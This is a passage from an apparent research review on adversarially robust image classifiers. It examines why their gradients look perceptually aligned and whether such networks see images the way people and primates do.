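where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the gradient, so the same formula measures how well the gradient lines up with the image. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. For a fixed image, the boundary is furthest away when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image (or of its negative).

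Take an "image" with two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1:

| Weights | Score | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −2) | 0.8 | 0.18 |

The third classifier gives a higher score than the second but is much easier to fool, because its gradient points in a direction that has little to do with the image.

Adding a constant to the score breaks the equality between alignment and distance to the boundary. With weights (1, 0) and a constant of −0.5, the alignment is still 0.6 but the boundary is only 0.1 away. In general, the distance is at most the alignment plus |b|/‖z‖, where b is the constant and z is the weight vector.

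The linear case also can't explain the observation by itself. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its saliency map can't show a dog for one photograph and a truck for the next. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image. For networks built from ReLUs, which are close to linear in a small region around each image, Etmann and colleagues split each class score exactly:

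score = x · gradient + β

Here β is the combined contribution of the network's constants. If a network has no constants, an estimate of the distance to the boundary equals the alignment, measured with the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the nearest competing class. Otherwise, β weakens the relationship between the two, as the constant b does.

To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and seven versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They made the networks robust by penalizing large gradients of the loss, without adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at a median distance of about 2.4, roughly where the constants' contribution to the score suddenly grew.

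For individual images, distance to the decision boundary and alignment between the gradient and the image were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. More robust ImageNet networks have better-aligned gradients on average, but a clear saliency map for one photograph does not indicate that the network is robust at that photograph. Etmann and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation on ImageNet to the dataset's complexity, which forces any accurate network to be far from linear.

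Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how clear people find a gradient. On MNIST the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to the product x · gradient, even when the gradient there correctly reflects the importance of a missing stroke. Alignment also depends on how the image file represents colour.

### Changes off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the network to be nearly linear. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixel values, and they model that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head slightly, stay on this surface and produce another plausible picture. Most changes, including random noise, move off the surface.

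The gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise u with an off-surface part u_off,

‖off-manifold gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖² = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

If the part of the gradient along the manifold has length 3 and the part off it has length 1, the off-manifold part accounts for a tenth of the gradient's squared length and a tenth of the network's average squared response to noise. A network that ignores off-manifold changes has no off-manifold part in its gradient, so the gradient must point towards other plausible pictures.

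The theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training would make a network insensitive to changes off the surface in particular, since the usual budgets allow perturbations in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the classification loss. A network has to respond to some changes along the surface, or it couldn't tell the classes apart. Responding to changes off the surface doesn't help it classify the training images, so a penalty on sensitivity can remove that response without reducing accuracy. They illustrate the argument with a penalty on the gradient's length and acknowledge that it isn't a rigorous proof.

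Even a gradient along the surface could highlight an irrelevant background, because changing the background also gives a plausible picture. The best possible classifier avoids this. Its gradient for class i is:

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇log p(x | j)

If the background is unrelated to the class, its contribution d is the same in every term. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total contribution is d − d = 0, and only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes remain.

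#### Small, medium and large amounts of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including ℓ2 adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. They used a second network to estimate 128 on-manifold directions around each image in the 3,072-dimensional input space. They then added random noise to the images, either along those directions or at right angles to them, and measured how much the ResNets' outputs changed.

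Nobody has the gradient of the best possible classifier, so the researchers used a substitute from a diffusion model trained to generate images. The substitute is the direction that makes the image more probable under that model. They measured its similarity to each network's gradient with LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Addepalli and colleagues also used.

| Strength of robust training | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Clean accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradient |
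|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | larger than on-manifold | normal | high | low |
| Medium | smaller than on-manifold | about the same as before | still high | highest |
| Excessive | small | falls | falls steeply | falls again |

Larger budgets improve the gradients only up to a point. On ImageNet, the gradients of the pretrained networks from Salman and colleagues' transfer study only improved as the budget grew. But when Srinivas and colleagues trained their own networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the strongest training lowered both accuracy and similarity.

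The decline at excessive strength resembles the failure on MNIST, where networks trained with large budgets ignored changes that turned one digit into another. Such changes can lead from one plausible picture to another, so a network that ignores them no longer responds to changes along the surface either. The comparison is limited because Srinivas and colleagues used random noise rather than attacks and didn't have anyone relabel the altered images, so their peak may not fall at the budget where true labels start to change. They also used the AlexNet version of LPIPS, which couldn't separate label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones in Addepalli and colleagues' tests.

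### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

If off-manifold robustness is the cause, other ways of making a network robust should have the same effect. Kaur and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = average over noise ε of f(x + ε)

The averaged classifier's prediction provably stays constant within some ℓ2 distance of the input. Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with random noise added, without searching for harmful perturbations. They then altered pictures by following the gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step, again with a budget of 40, and the results resembled the target class.

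When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, features of the target appeared scattered across the picture, while at 1.0 a single coherent object tended to appear. More noise also makes the smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate.

Smoothing might improve the gradient pictures in two ways. Training on noisy images changes what the network learns, and averaging over noisy copies of an image cancels some of the noise in any gradient. Researchers had already used averaging for this second reason, to clean up the saliency maps of ordinary networks. Pang and colleagues give some theoretical support for the training effect by showing that a term that aligns gradients can be derived from the loss on noisy images.

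#### Training for alignment

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients and then measured their robustness, without showing the networks any perturbed images. Their loss is:

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ over classes c of [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))]

Here g(x, c) is the target direction for the gradient for class c, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. Ganz and colleagues tried four choices of g. Three point from x towards an image that represents class c: an arbitrary training image from the class, the class average, or the image in the class nearest to x. The fourth is a diffusion model's gradient for images of class c minus its gradient for images in general.

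They tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned, one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned, nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
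| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four versions were far more robust than the ordinary network, but they lost 12 to 15 points of clean accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network did. The diffusion version of alignment training kept 30.4% accuracy against a larger ℓ2 attack of 1.0, compared with 18.8% for the ℓ2-trained network, but it kept only 1.9% under an ℓ∞ attack of 16/255.

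The alignment term helped most where adversarial training works poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 43.5% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, compared with 54.9% and 28.3% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues also added the term to TRADES on CIFAR-10, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8% and clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

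It is less clear how much of this is due to perception. The one-image version trains the gradient for "cat" to point toward the same cat picture from every input. This is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², where r is the cat picture, so the network learns something close to a comparison with a fixed template. A template score changes smoothly with the image, which alone could make the network harder to fool. The diffusion version has a different confound, because it gives the classifier information another model learned about images. Still, Ganz and colleagues found that raising λ improved both the visible changes and the robustness.

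Other training methods also link robustness to meaningful gradients. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used saliency maps to imitate adversarial perturbations during training. This improved robustness, and finer maps improved it more. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) trained a network's internal representation to keep information about the image even under attack, and found less noisy saliency maps on CIFAR-10.

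### Inverting a representation

A gradient describes only small changes around one image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at what a network's last hidden layer preserves of the whole picture. As Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust training images, they changed a source image x₁ until its representation R matched that of a target image x₂:

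minimize over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

When a source image is altered until its representation in an ordinary ResNet-50 nearly equals that of a completely different target image, it tends to look almost the same as before. If the ResNet-50 was ℓ2 adversarially trained, the altered source looks like the target instead, even when the source is pure noise. This also happens with targets from classes that were not in the training data.

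Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit on the length of δ. A small change to the source was enough to bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target's. For the robust network, this took a change much larger than its training budget. Adversarial training had therefore affected how the representation responds to perturbations much larger than those used in training.

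They also maximized single coordinates of the representation. In the robust network, maximizing a given coordinate produced the same recognizable pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test images that activated the coordinate most. In the ordinary network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found that a recognizable pattern can be a colour or texture rather than a whole object.

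Engstrom and colleagues attribute the results to the choice of budget. If people ignore every permitted change, training a network to ignore those changes makes it more likely to use the features that people use. The explanation therefore holds only for budgets below the label-change distance.

### Generating and repairing images

A robust classifier can also serve as a crude image generator. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) starts from a random blurry pattern with the typical colours and layout of a class, then adjusts the pattern along the gradient that raises the classifier's score for that class. The method needs no separate image-generating network.

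Kaur and colleagues repeated this with their smoothed classifier. The pictures resembled the right classes but often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, came out as several overlapping dishes. One might expect this if a classifier can recognize a class from its parts, since adding more parts keeps raising the score.

To repair a picture with a missing region, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* minimizes:

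L(x′, y) + λ · ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

The mask m is 1 for damaged pixels and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term raises the classifier's score for class y on the repaired picture x′. The second penalizes changes outside the damaged region. The label y is usually available even for a damaged picture, because the classifier can predict it from the undamaged pixels. The repair is plausible but may not match the original, since the original values of the damaged pixels are lost.

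### Whether the gradient explains the decision

A saliency map that outlines the object doesn't prove that the network used the object, though the outline may lead people to trust the map. Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose striking maps don't depend on how the model behaves. Such maps can't explain the model because they would look the same if its behavior changed.

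The plain gradient is, by definition, the network's response to very small changes in its input. An ordinary network's noisy gradient may therefore accurately show that the network relies on patterns people can't see. Replacing it with a cleaner picture would make the explanation more pleasing but less accurate.

The gradient can still leave out much of what determined the score. In Etmann and colleagues' formula, score = x · gradient + β, the part left out is β. In the least robust of their ImageNet networks, the median size of x · gradient was about 40% of the median gap between the top two class scores. It rose to almost 100% in the most robust network. This is some evidence that robust networks' gradients are more informative as well as clearer, although a comparison of medians needn't hold for any particular image.

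Srinivas and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, with a dataset modelled on earlier work by Shah and colleagues. Each image contains an MNIST digit and, above or below it, the letter A. The letter is always the same, so it gives no information about the class. They added noise to just the digit or just the letter and measured the change in the network's output, which doesn't depend on how people judge the gradients' appearance. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network, whose gradients also looked perceptually aligned.

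The letter is an easy case because it carries no information. In real photographs, the background often helps to predict the class, and Moayeri and colleagues found that robust networks rely on backgrounds more than ordinary ones do. A faithful map for such a network should highlight the background, though people might prefer one that shows only the object. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if every part of the image helps to identify the class, even the best classifier's gradient will highlight the whole image.

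### Counterfactual images

A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive, but not what would have to change. A counterfactual image answers that with an altered version of the picture, as close as possible to the original, that the network puts in another class. The search minimizes:

distance(x, x′) + λ · L(f(x′), new class)

Adversarial attacks can use the same formula. With a pixel norm and an ordinary network, the closest image that changes the prediction is usually the original plus invisible noise, so a person learns nothing from it.

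Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, change the distance. They measure how far two images differ in the internal layers of a robust network, where a change that people can't see counts for little progress towards another class. An image generator supplies a path of pictures from the original to an example of the new class, and the method works in two stages:

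1. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the pictures in between until each step changes the robust network's layers as little as possible.
2. Release the far end and pull it back towards the original, while the network being explained still assigns it to the new class.

Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three image datasets. They explain ordinary networks and use the robust network only to measure distance, which creates its own faithfulness problem. If an ordinary network bases a decision partly on fragile patterns, a method designed to avoid those patterns will show a visible change that would alter the decision but leave out an invisible change that would alter it more easily.

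Robust gradients are also used in image generators. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to detect when a partly generated image has drifted off the path to a realistic one, and use the classifier's gradient to push the image back. They add adversarial training and a gradient-alignment term to keep that gradient stable and meaningful.

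### The cost to privacy

If following a robust network's gradients produces recognizable pictures of a class, it can also expose the training data for that class. In a face-recognition network, each class is a person. In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct a person's face from such a network, and the features that make robust networks easier to visualize could also make this easier.

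Earlier work by Torp and colleagues had found a formula that used clean and adversarial accuracy to predict how much a network leaked, but only for three kinds of privacy defence. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, applied it to a wider range of training methods. At first it fitted poorly, with a score of 0.317 where 1 would be perfect. Adversarially trained networks were among the exceptions and seemed to leak far less than their robustness predicted.

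Smith and colleagues found that the measurements were partly responsible. Studies usually evaluate a reconstructed face by checking whether a separate, ordinarily trained network recognizes the person. For one adversarially trained face network, this evaluation network recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one recognized 90.1% of the same images. With the adversarially trained evaluation network and attacks better suited to each defence, the original formula's score rose to 0.740.

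Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as ground truth. The adversarially trained judge may detect facial structure that the ordinary one misses, but it may also rely on features that it shares with the attacked network and that people would not use to recognize anyone. The relationship is also only a correlation across training methods, so a defence might still protect the training data without making the network less robust.

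## Whether people and robust models see the same things

Pictures made by following a robust network's gradients often look right to people, so it is tempting to conclude that the network sees what people see. That could mean at least three things:

- people can recognize what a feature in the network responds to;
- people and the network treat the same images as equivalent;
- people and the network draw the boundaries between classes in the same places.

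None of these implies the others. A model might tell cars from motorcycles by counting wheels. People could easily recognize what its one feature responds to. But the model would treat a car and a shopping trolley as equivalent, which people don't, and it might call a three-wheeled car a motorcycle. On ordinary photographs of cars and motorcycles, it would still agree with people nearly every time.

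### Recognizing what a feature responds to

Engstrom and colleagues found that maximizing one coordinate of a robust network's representation produces a recognizable pattern. The pattern alone isn't enough to explain the network, because the coordinate may also respond to other things. For example, a coordinate whose pattern looks like a dog's ear might also respond to folded cloth.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used extensive psychophysical experiments, which measure perception through people's responses to images, to test how well people could make sense of individual units in vision models. The models differed in size, training data, architecture and training scheme, but none of these differences made the units easier to interpret. The paper concludes that better performance doesn't by itself make models more interpretable, so researchers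 have to design for interpretability.

This is evidence against a large benefit from any of the usual training methods, though adversarial training could still have a small one. The evidence also doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, since a unit can respond most strongly to a pattern that people recognize and still respond to ordinary photographs in ways that people find hard to follow.

The experiments assume that each feature corresponds to a single unit, but *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* acknowledges that networks may encode features in other ways. If a layer stores its features in superposition, adversarial training could make their directions clearer without making single neurons clearer.

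### Images that a network can't tell apart

A model metamer is an image that a network represents in the same way as some natural image, although the two may look completely different to people. If a layer gives the same outputs for both, everything after that layer has to treat them the same. So metamers show which differences a network ignores, and people can then judge whether they would ignore them too. (Sensitivity-based adversarial examples test the reverse.)

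Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, made metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting it to minimize:

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λ · R(x)

Here x_t is the natural image to match, g is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and R is an optional term that steers how the result looks. With R = 0, this is close to the inversion experiment of Engstrom and colleagues.

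Nanda and colleagues gave online workers two tasks that used images made with R = 0. In the first, workers saw a metamer and chose whether it looked more like the natural image or the noise it started from. In the second, they matched metamers to three natural images, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Each survey had 100 images and three workers. The robust networks were trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

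| Dataset and network | Robust, looks like the natural image | Robust, matched correctly | Ordinary, looks like the natural image | Ordinary, matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 97.5% | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 38.8% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 82.0% | 84.5% | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 9.8% | 42.4% |
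| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

The difference between robust and ordinary networks is very large, and it doesn't depend on impressions of a few chosen pictures. But choosing between a photograph and noise is an easy test, since a blurry picture with roughly the right colours would pass. In the harder matching task, people matched the robust networks' metamers correctly 88% to 97% of the time, even when the three ImageNet pictures were chosen to be similar.

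Robust accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation. On CIFAR-10, the robust VGG-16 and ResNet-18 had similar robust accuracies (48.4% and 50.9%), yet people found the VGG-16's metamers much less like the originals. In further comparisons, Nanda and colleagues got the best results from networks with residual connections (which let a layer's input skip past it) that learned by contrastive training on adversarially altered images.

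#### How the search changes the answer

The workers judged only the metamers made with R = 0. Nanda and colleagues also tried two other choices of R. One favours smooth, natural-looking images, as many feature-visualization methods do. The other rewards images for looking different from the natural image, as measured by LPIPS, the perceptual distance. To compare all three kinds, they used LPIPS in place of human judges. Each cell shows how often LPIPS placed the metamer closer to the natural image than to the starting noise:

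| Network | R = 0 | R favours natural-looking images | R favours a different appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, robust | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, robust | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |

A search that favours natural-looking images can make even an ordinary network seem to agree with people about some of the images that look the same, because the term favouring such images creates part of the resemblance. Nanda and colleagues think choices like this explain why earlier studies disagreed about ordinary networks. They recommend R = 0 for comparing networks, since the other two searches push the result up or down.

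The last column is evidence on whether people and robust networks treat the same images as equivalent. A robust network's responses usually match people's on metamers found by a plain search from noise. But a search for disagreements can nearly always find some, even for a robust network. So adversarial training seems to remove the mismatches that are easiest to find but leave others.

The exact figures in that column are less reliable, because LPIPS was used both to make the images and to score them. A search can exploit a weakness in LPIPS, as an attack does with a classifier, and no workers checked these images. LPIPS is also generally a rough stand-in for human judgment. In the survey comparison on the plain metamers of the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, LPIPS selected the natural image about 54% of the time, while people chose it 99.5% of the time. Nanda and colleagues do show examples in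 which the robust network's metamers look nothing like the natural image.

Networks differ from each other, as well as from people, in what they recognize. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognize a model's metamers, other models usually couldn't either. This suggests that many of the differences a network ignores are peculiar to that network, because networks that all shared a single non-human way of seeing would recognize one another's metamers.

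### Where the class boundaries lie

Most ordinary photographs are far from any class boundary, so a person and a model can agree on nearly all of them even if their boundaries differ. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for controversial stimuli, images that two models confidently put in different classes, and asked people which model was right.

They used the four robust ImageNet models described earlier (ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L). For each pair of models, the search went like this:

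1. Choose two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and assign one to each model.
2. Generate an image with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search controls 130 numbers, of which 128 determine the details and two set the mixture of the two classes.
3. Score the image by how much probability each model gives to its assigned class.
4. Try new numbers close to the ones that scored best, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
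5. Do this from at least eight starting points, and keep the three images on which the less confident model is most confident.

With six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes, this gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Using BigGAN matters because earlier searches that changed pixels directly, with robust models on both sides, often produced images that people couldn't recognize. A model's answer for such an image is weak evidence of where it separates lions from race cars.

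Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, with no time limit. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". Ten people saw each image.

| Model | Agreement with people on images made to target it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |

A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which model's images they were judging. So people mostly agreed about what the images showed, but the models predicted their choices no better than chance. The models did no better on images where all ten people agreed, scoring between 45.3% and 54.5%. Their scores also stayed near 50% when people said they were certain.

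Reznik and colleagues found slightly more agreement when they took confidence into account. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10. The other two models' scores were not clearly different from zero.

#### A severe test, not an average

The search selected these images because two models disagreed about them, so the figures don't mean that robust models disagree with people about half of all images. When two models give opposite answers and a person has to pick one, exactly one model matches the person. The four models' scores therefore had to average about 50%, as they do.

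Suppose that two models each agree with people on 95% of a set of images and make their mistakes independently. They disagree with each other on about 9.5% of the images. On those images, each model agrees with people half the time, so both get the same score as two models that are guessing. If one model agreed with people on every image, it would score 100% on the disagreements and the other would score 0%.

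None of the four models won. A model that placed its boundaries where people do would have agreed with people whichever model it was compared with. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case by generating artificial answers from each model's own predictions, with about as much variation as real people show. The model that supplied the answers then scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The test can therefore detect a model whose boundaries match people's, and none of the four models had such boundaries.

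The search shows that there are recognizable images on which each model's judgments differ from people's. It can't show how often such images occur in ordinary use, just as a successful attack doesn't show how often natural noise would have the same effect.

#### Models that the search didn't target

Part of the mismatch is specific to the targeted models. Each of the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other highly ranked robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

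The gap of 14 points is a fairer comparison than the coin-toss result, because the search targeted neither these 17 models nor the participants. People may have blind spots of their own, but no one can run thousands of searches on a person to find them. This makes the comparison between people and the four targeted models less fair, but it matters much less for the other 17. The gap could still be much smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images are unusual and came from searches against robust models, which may share some weaknesses with other robust models.

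Across the 17 models, agreement with people had no clear relationship with clean accuracy or with robustness, measured as accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. With so few models, the comparison could miss a moderate effect, and it included only highly robust models.

Reznik and colleagues didn't include ordinary models, so their results don't show whether adversarial training brings boundaries closer to people's. Earlier work they cite, by Golan and colleagues in 2020, suggests it does. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, when a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed about a controversial image, people tended to agree with the robust one.

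An imperfect match is not surprising, because adversarial training constrains a model's answers only near the training images, and the controversial images need not be near any of them. Generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like, might match people better there. Golan and colleagues found that these classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary classifiers did on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody has repeated that comparison on ImageNet.

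### How much of image space a class takes up

A boundary can also be in the wrong place because a class includes far too many images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives more than 90% probability of being in that class, and estimates how many dimensions this set has.

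They sample the set by starting from random noise, following the gradient of the class's log-probability, and stopping once the probability exceeds 90%. They then measure how the samples vary. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j, the number of dimensions is:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The participation ratio measures how many directions the variance is effectively spread across. It is 4 for four directions with equal variance, but about 1.9 for variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, because most of the variance is along one direction.

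| Images | Participation ratio | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer dimensions in the set of images they confidently assign to a class. Salvatore and colleagues call the remaining difference between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. On their account, even the most robust networks confidently classify vastly more images as "cat" than people would.

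Most of the samples look like noise. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples for every class were unrecognizable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for horses, dogs and deer looked like the right animal, and those classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. Salvatore and colleagues made these judgments themselves rather than testing participants.

#### Why a larger set is easier to reach

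Salvatore and colleagues argue that the large number of dimensions causes adversarial examples, since a set that fills most of image space is close to every image. They illustrate this by modelling the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. For a random image, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid's surface is roughly:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the average of 512 between two random images. In the simulation, it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

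The direction of the effect is plausible, but a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a length of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid model alone therefore doesn't explain attacks within that budget. The distances measured in real networks do approach zero as the number of dimensions grows.

The sampling method may produce part of that relationship. If a network accepts an image after only a tiny change to the starting noise, the samples are still mostly noise, which varies about equally in every direction. A short distance to the set then produces a high participation ratio, whatever the shape of the set. This weakens the correlation as evidence that dimension causes fragility.

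The comparison with people is also indirect, because it uses photographs from a dataset to represent all the images that people would call a cat. People also recognize cats in drawings and grainy pictures, and faint noise can vary in every direction without making a cat unrecognizable. This noise has little effect on the participation ratio, which gives little weight to directions with little variance, but people would still accept more images as cats than the photographs suggest. To measure directly what people recognize as a cat, researchers would have to ask them about images from well outside the dataset.

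### Comparing many networks

If robustness and human-like vision were closely linked, networks that score well on one should score well on the other. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, tested this with 144 ImageNet networks and 105 benchmarks from BrainScore, a library of tests that compare networks with biological vision. The neural benchmarks compare a network's internal outputs with recordings from the visual cortex, the behavioural ones compare its answers and mistakes with people's, and the engineering ones measure accuracy on tasks such as recognizing distorted pictures.

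They averaged each network's scores within each group and fitted a straight line to predict the network's accuracy under AutoAttack from these averages. The table shows R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy that the line explains.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

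Average similarity to biological vision is therefore a very weak indicator of robustness. However, the largest budget tested was only a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets because larger ones would have reduced many of the networks to zero accuracy, making their robustness impossible to compare. The results mostly concern small differences in robustness among many kinds of networks, rather than the effect of training a network at 4/255.

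Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness. At the largest budget, the best predictor among the neural benchmarks was similarity to an early visual area's responses to natural textures. Among the engineering benchmarks, it was a preference for shape over texture when the two conflict, which fits Zhang and Zhu's finding that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. But 105 benchmarks at three budgets give 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance if none were real, so the pattern across related benchmarks is more convincing than any single result.

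#### Whether attacks hit the parts that people use

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked at where in an image an attack makes its changes. They argue that an attack on a human-like model should have to change the parts people need to recognize the object, such as an animal's face, and would then affect people too. An attack that changes the background might fool a model without changing people's answers.

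They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures for which an earlier project, ClickMe, had collected maps of the parts that people find useful for recognizing the object. For each of 283 networks, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation of each picture that changed the network's classification. They recorded the perturbation's length and the correlation between its location and the human map.

More accurate networks needed larger perturbations, but those perturbations matched the human maps less well. For the most accurate network, at 89.6%, the perturbations had a correlation of −0.15 with the maps, so they tended to fall outside the parts that people use. For a smaller network with 79.0% accuracy, the correlation was 0.38.

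The adversarially trained networks were partial exceptions. Fooling them took large perturbations, and they matched the human maps moderately well, though they were relatively inaccurate on clean images. But attacks on them changed the surroundings at least as much as the object, which is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained models rely more on backgrounds.

Linsley and colleagues got a closer match with the neural harmonizer, a training method that adds a loss term to pull a network's gradients towards the human maps. A ResNet-50 trained this way withstood perturbations of 14.7 on average, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14 percentage points more accurate. Attacks on harmonized networks concentrated on parts of the picture such as a monkey's face.

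The perturbation lengths are probably too large, since each attack had only three steps and a longer search might have found smaller changes. The maps show where people find useful information, not how they would react to a particular change there. An attack could alter a monkey's face without making it look like anything else. So a good match shows that the network and people rely on the same parts of an image, but not that they respond to the same patterns.

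### Evidence from primate vision

Recordings from monkeys' brains give a more favourable picture of robust networks. According to Linsley and colleagues, a 2022 study by Guo and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks and neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area involved in recognizing objects, tolerate similar amounts of adversarial perturbation. However, the networks and neurons could still be sensitive to completely different perturbations.

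Experiments that try to control neurons test the directions themselves. Researchers use a network to design images that should change the brain's activity in a particular way, then measure whether they do. Reznik and colleagues cite two such studies. In 2025 work by Gaziv and colleagues, images designed with robust networks influenced activity in the primate visual cortex. A 2026 study by Prince and colleagues achieved stronger control with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones. These results are good evidence that robust networks and biological vision are sensitive to some of the same image changes, and they agree with Gaziv and colleagues' earlier experiments on people.

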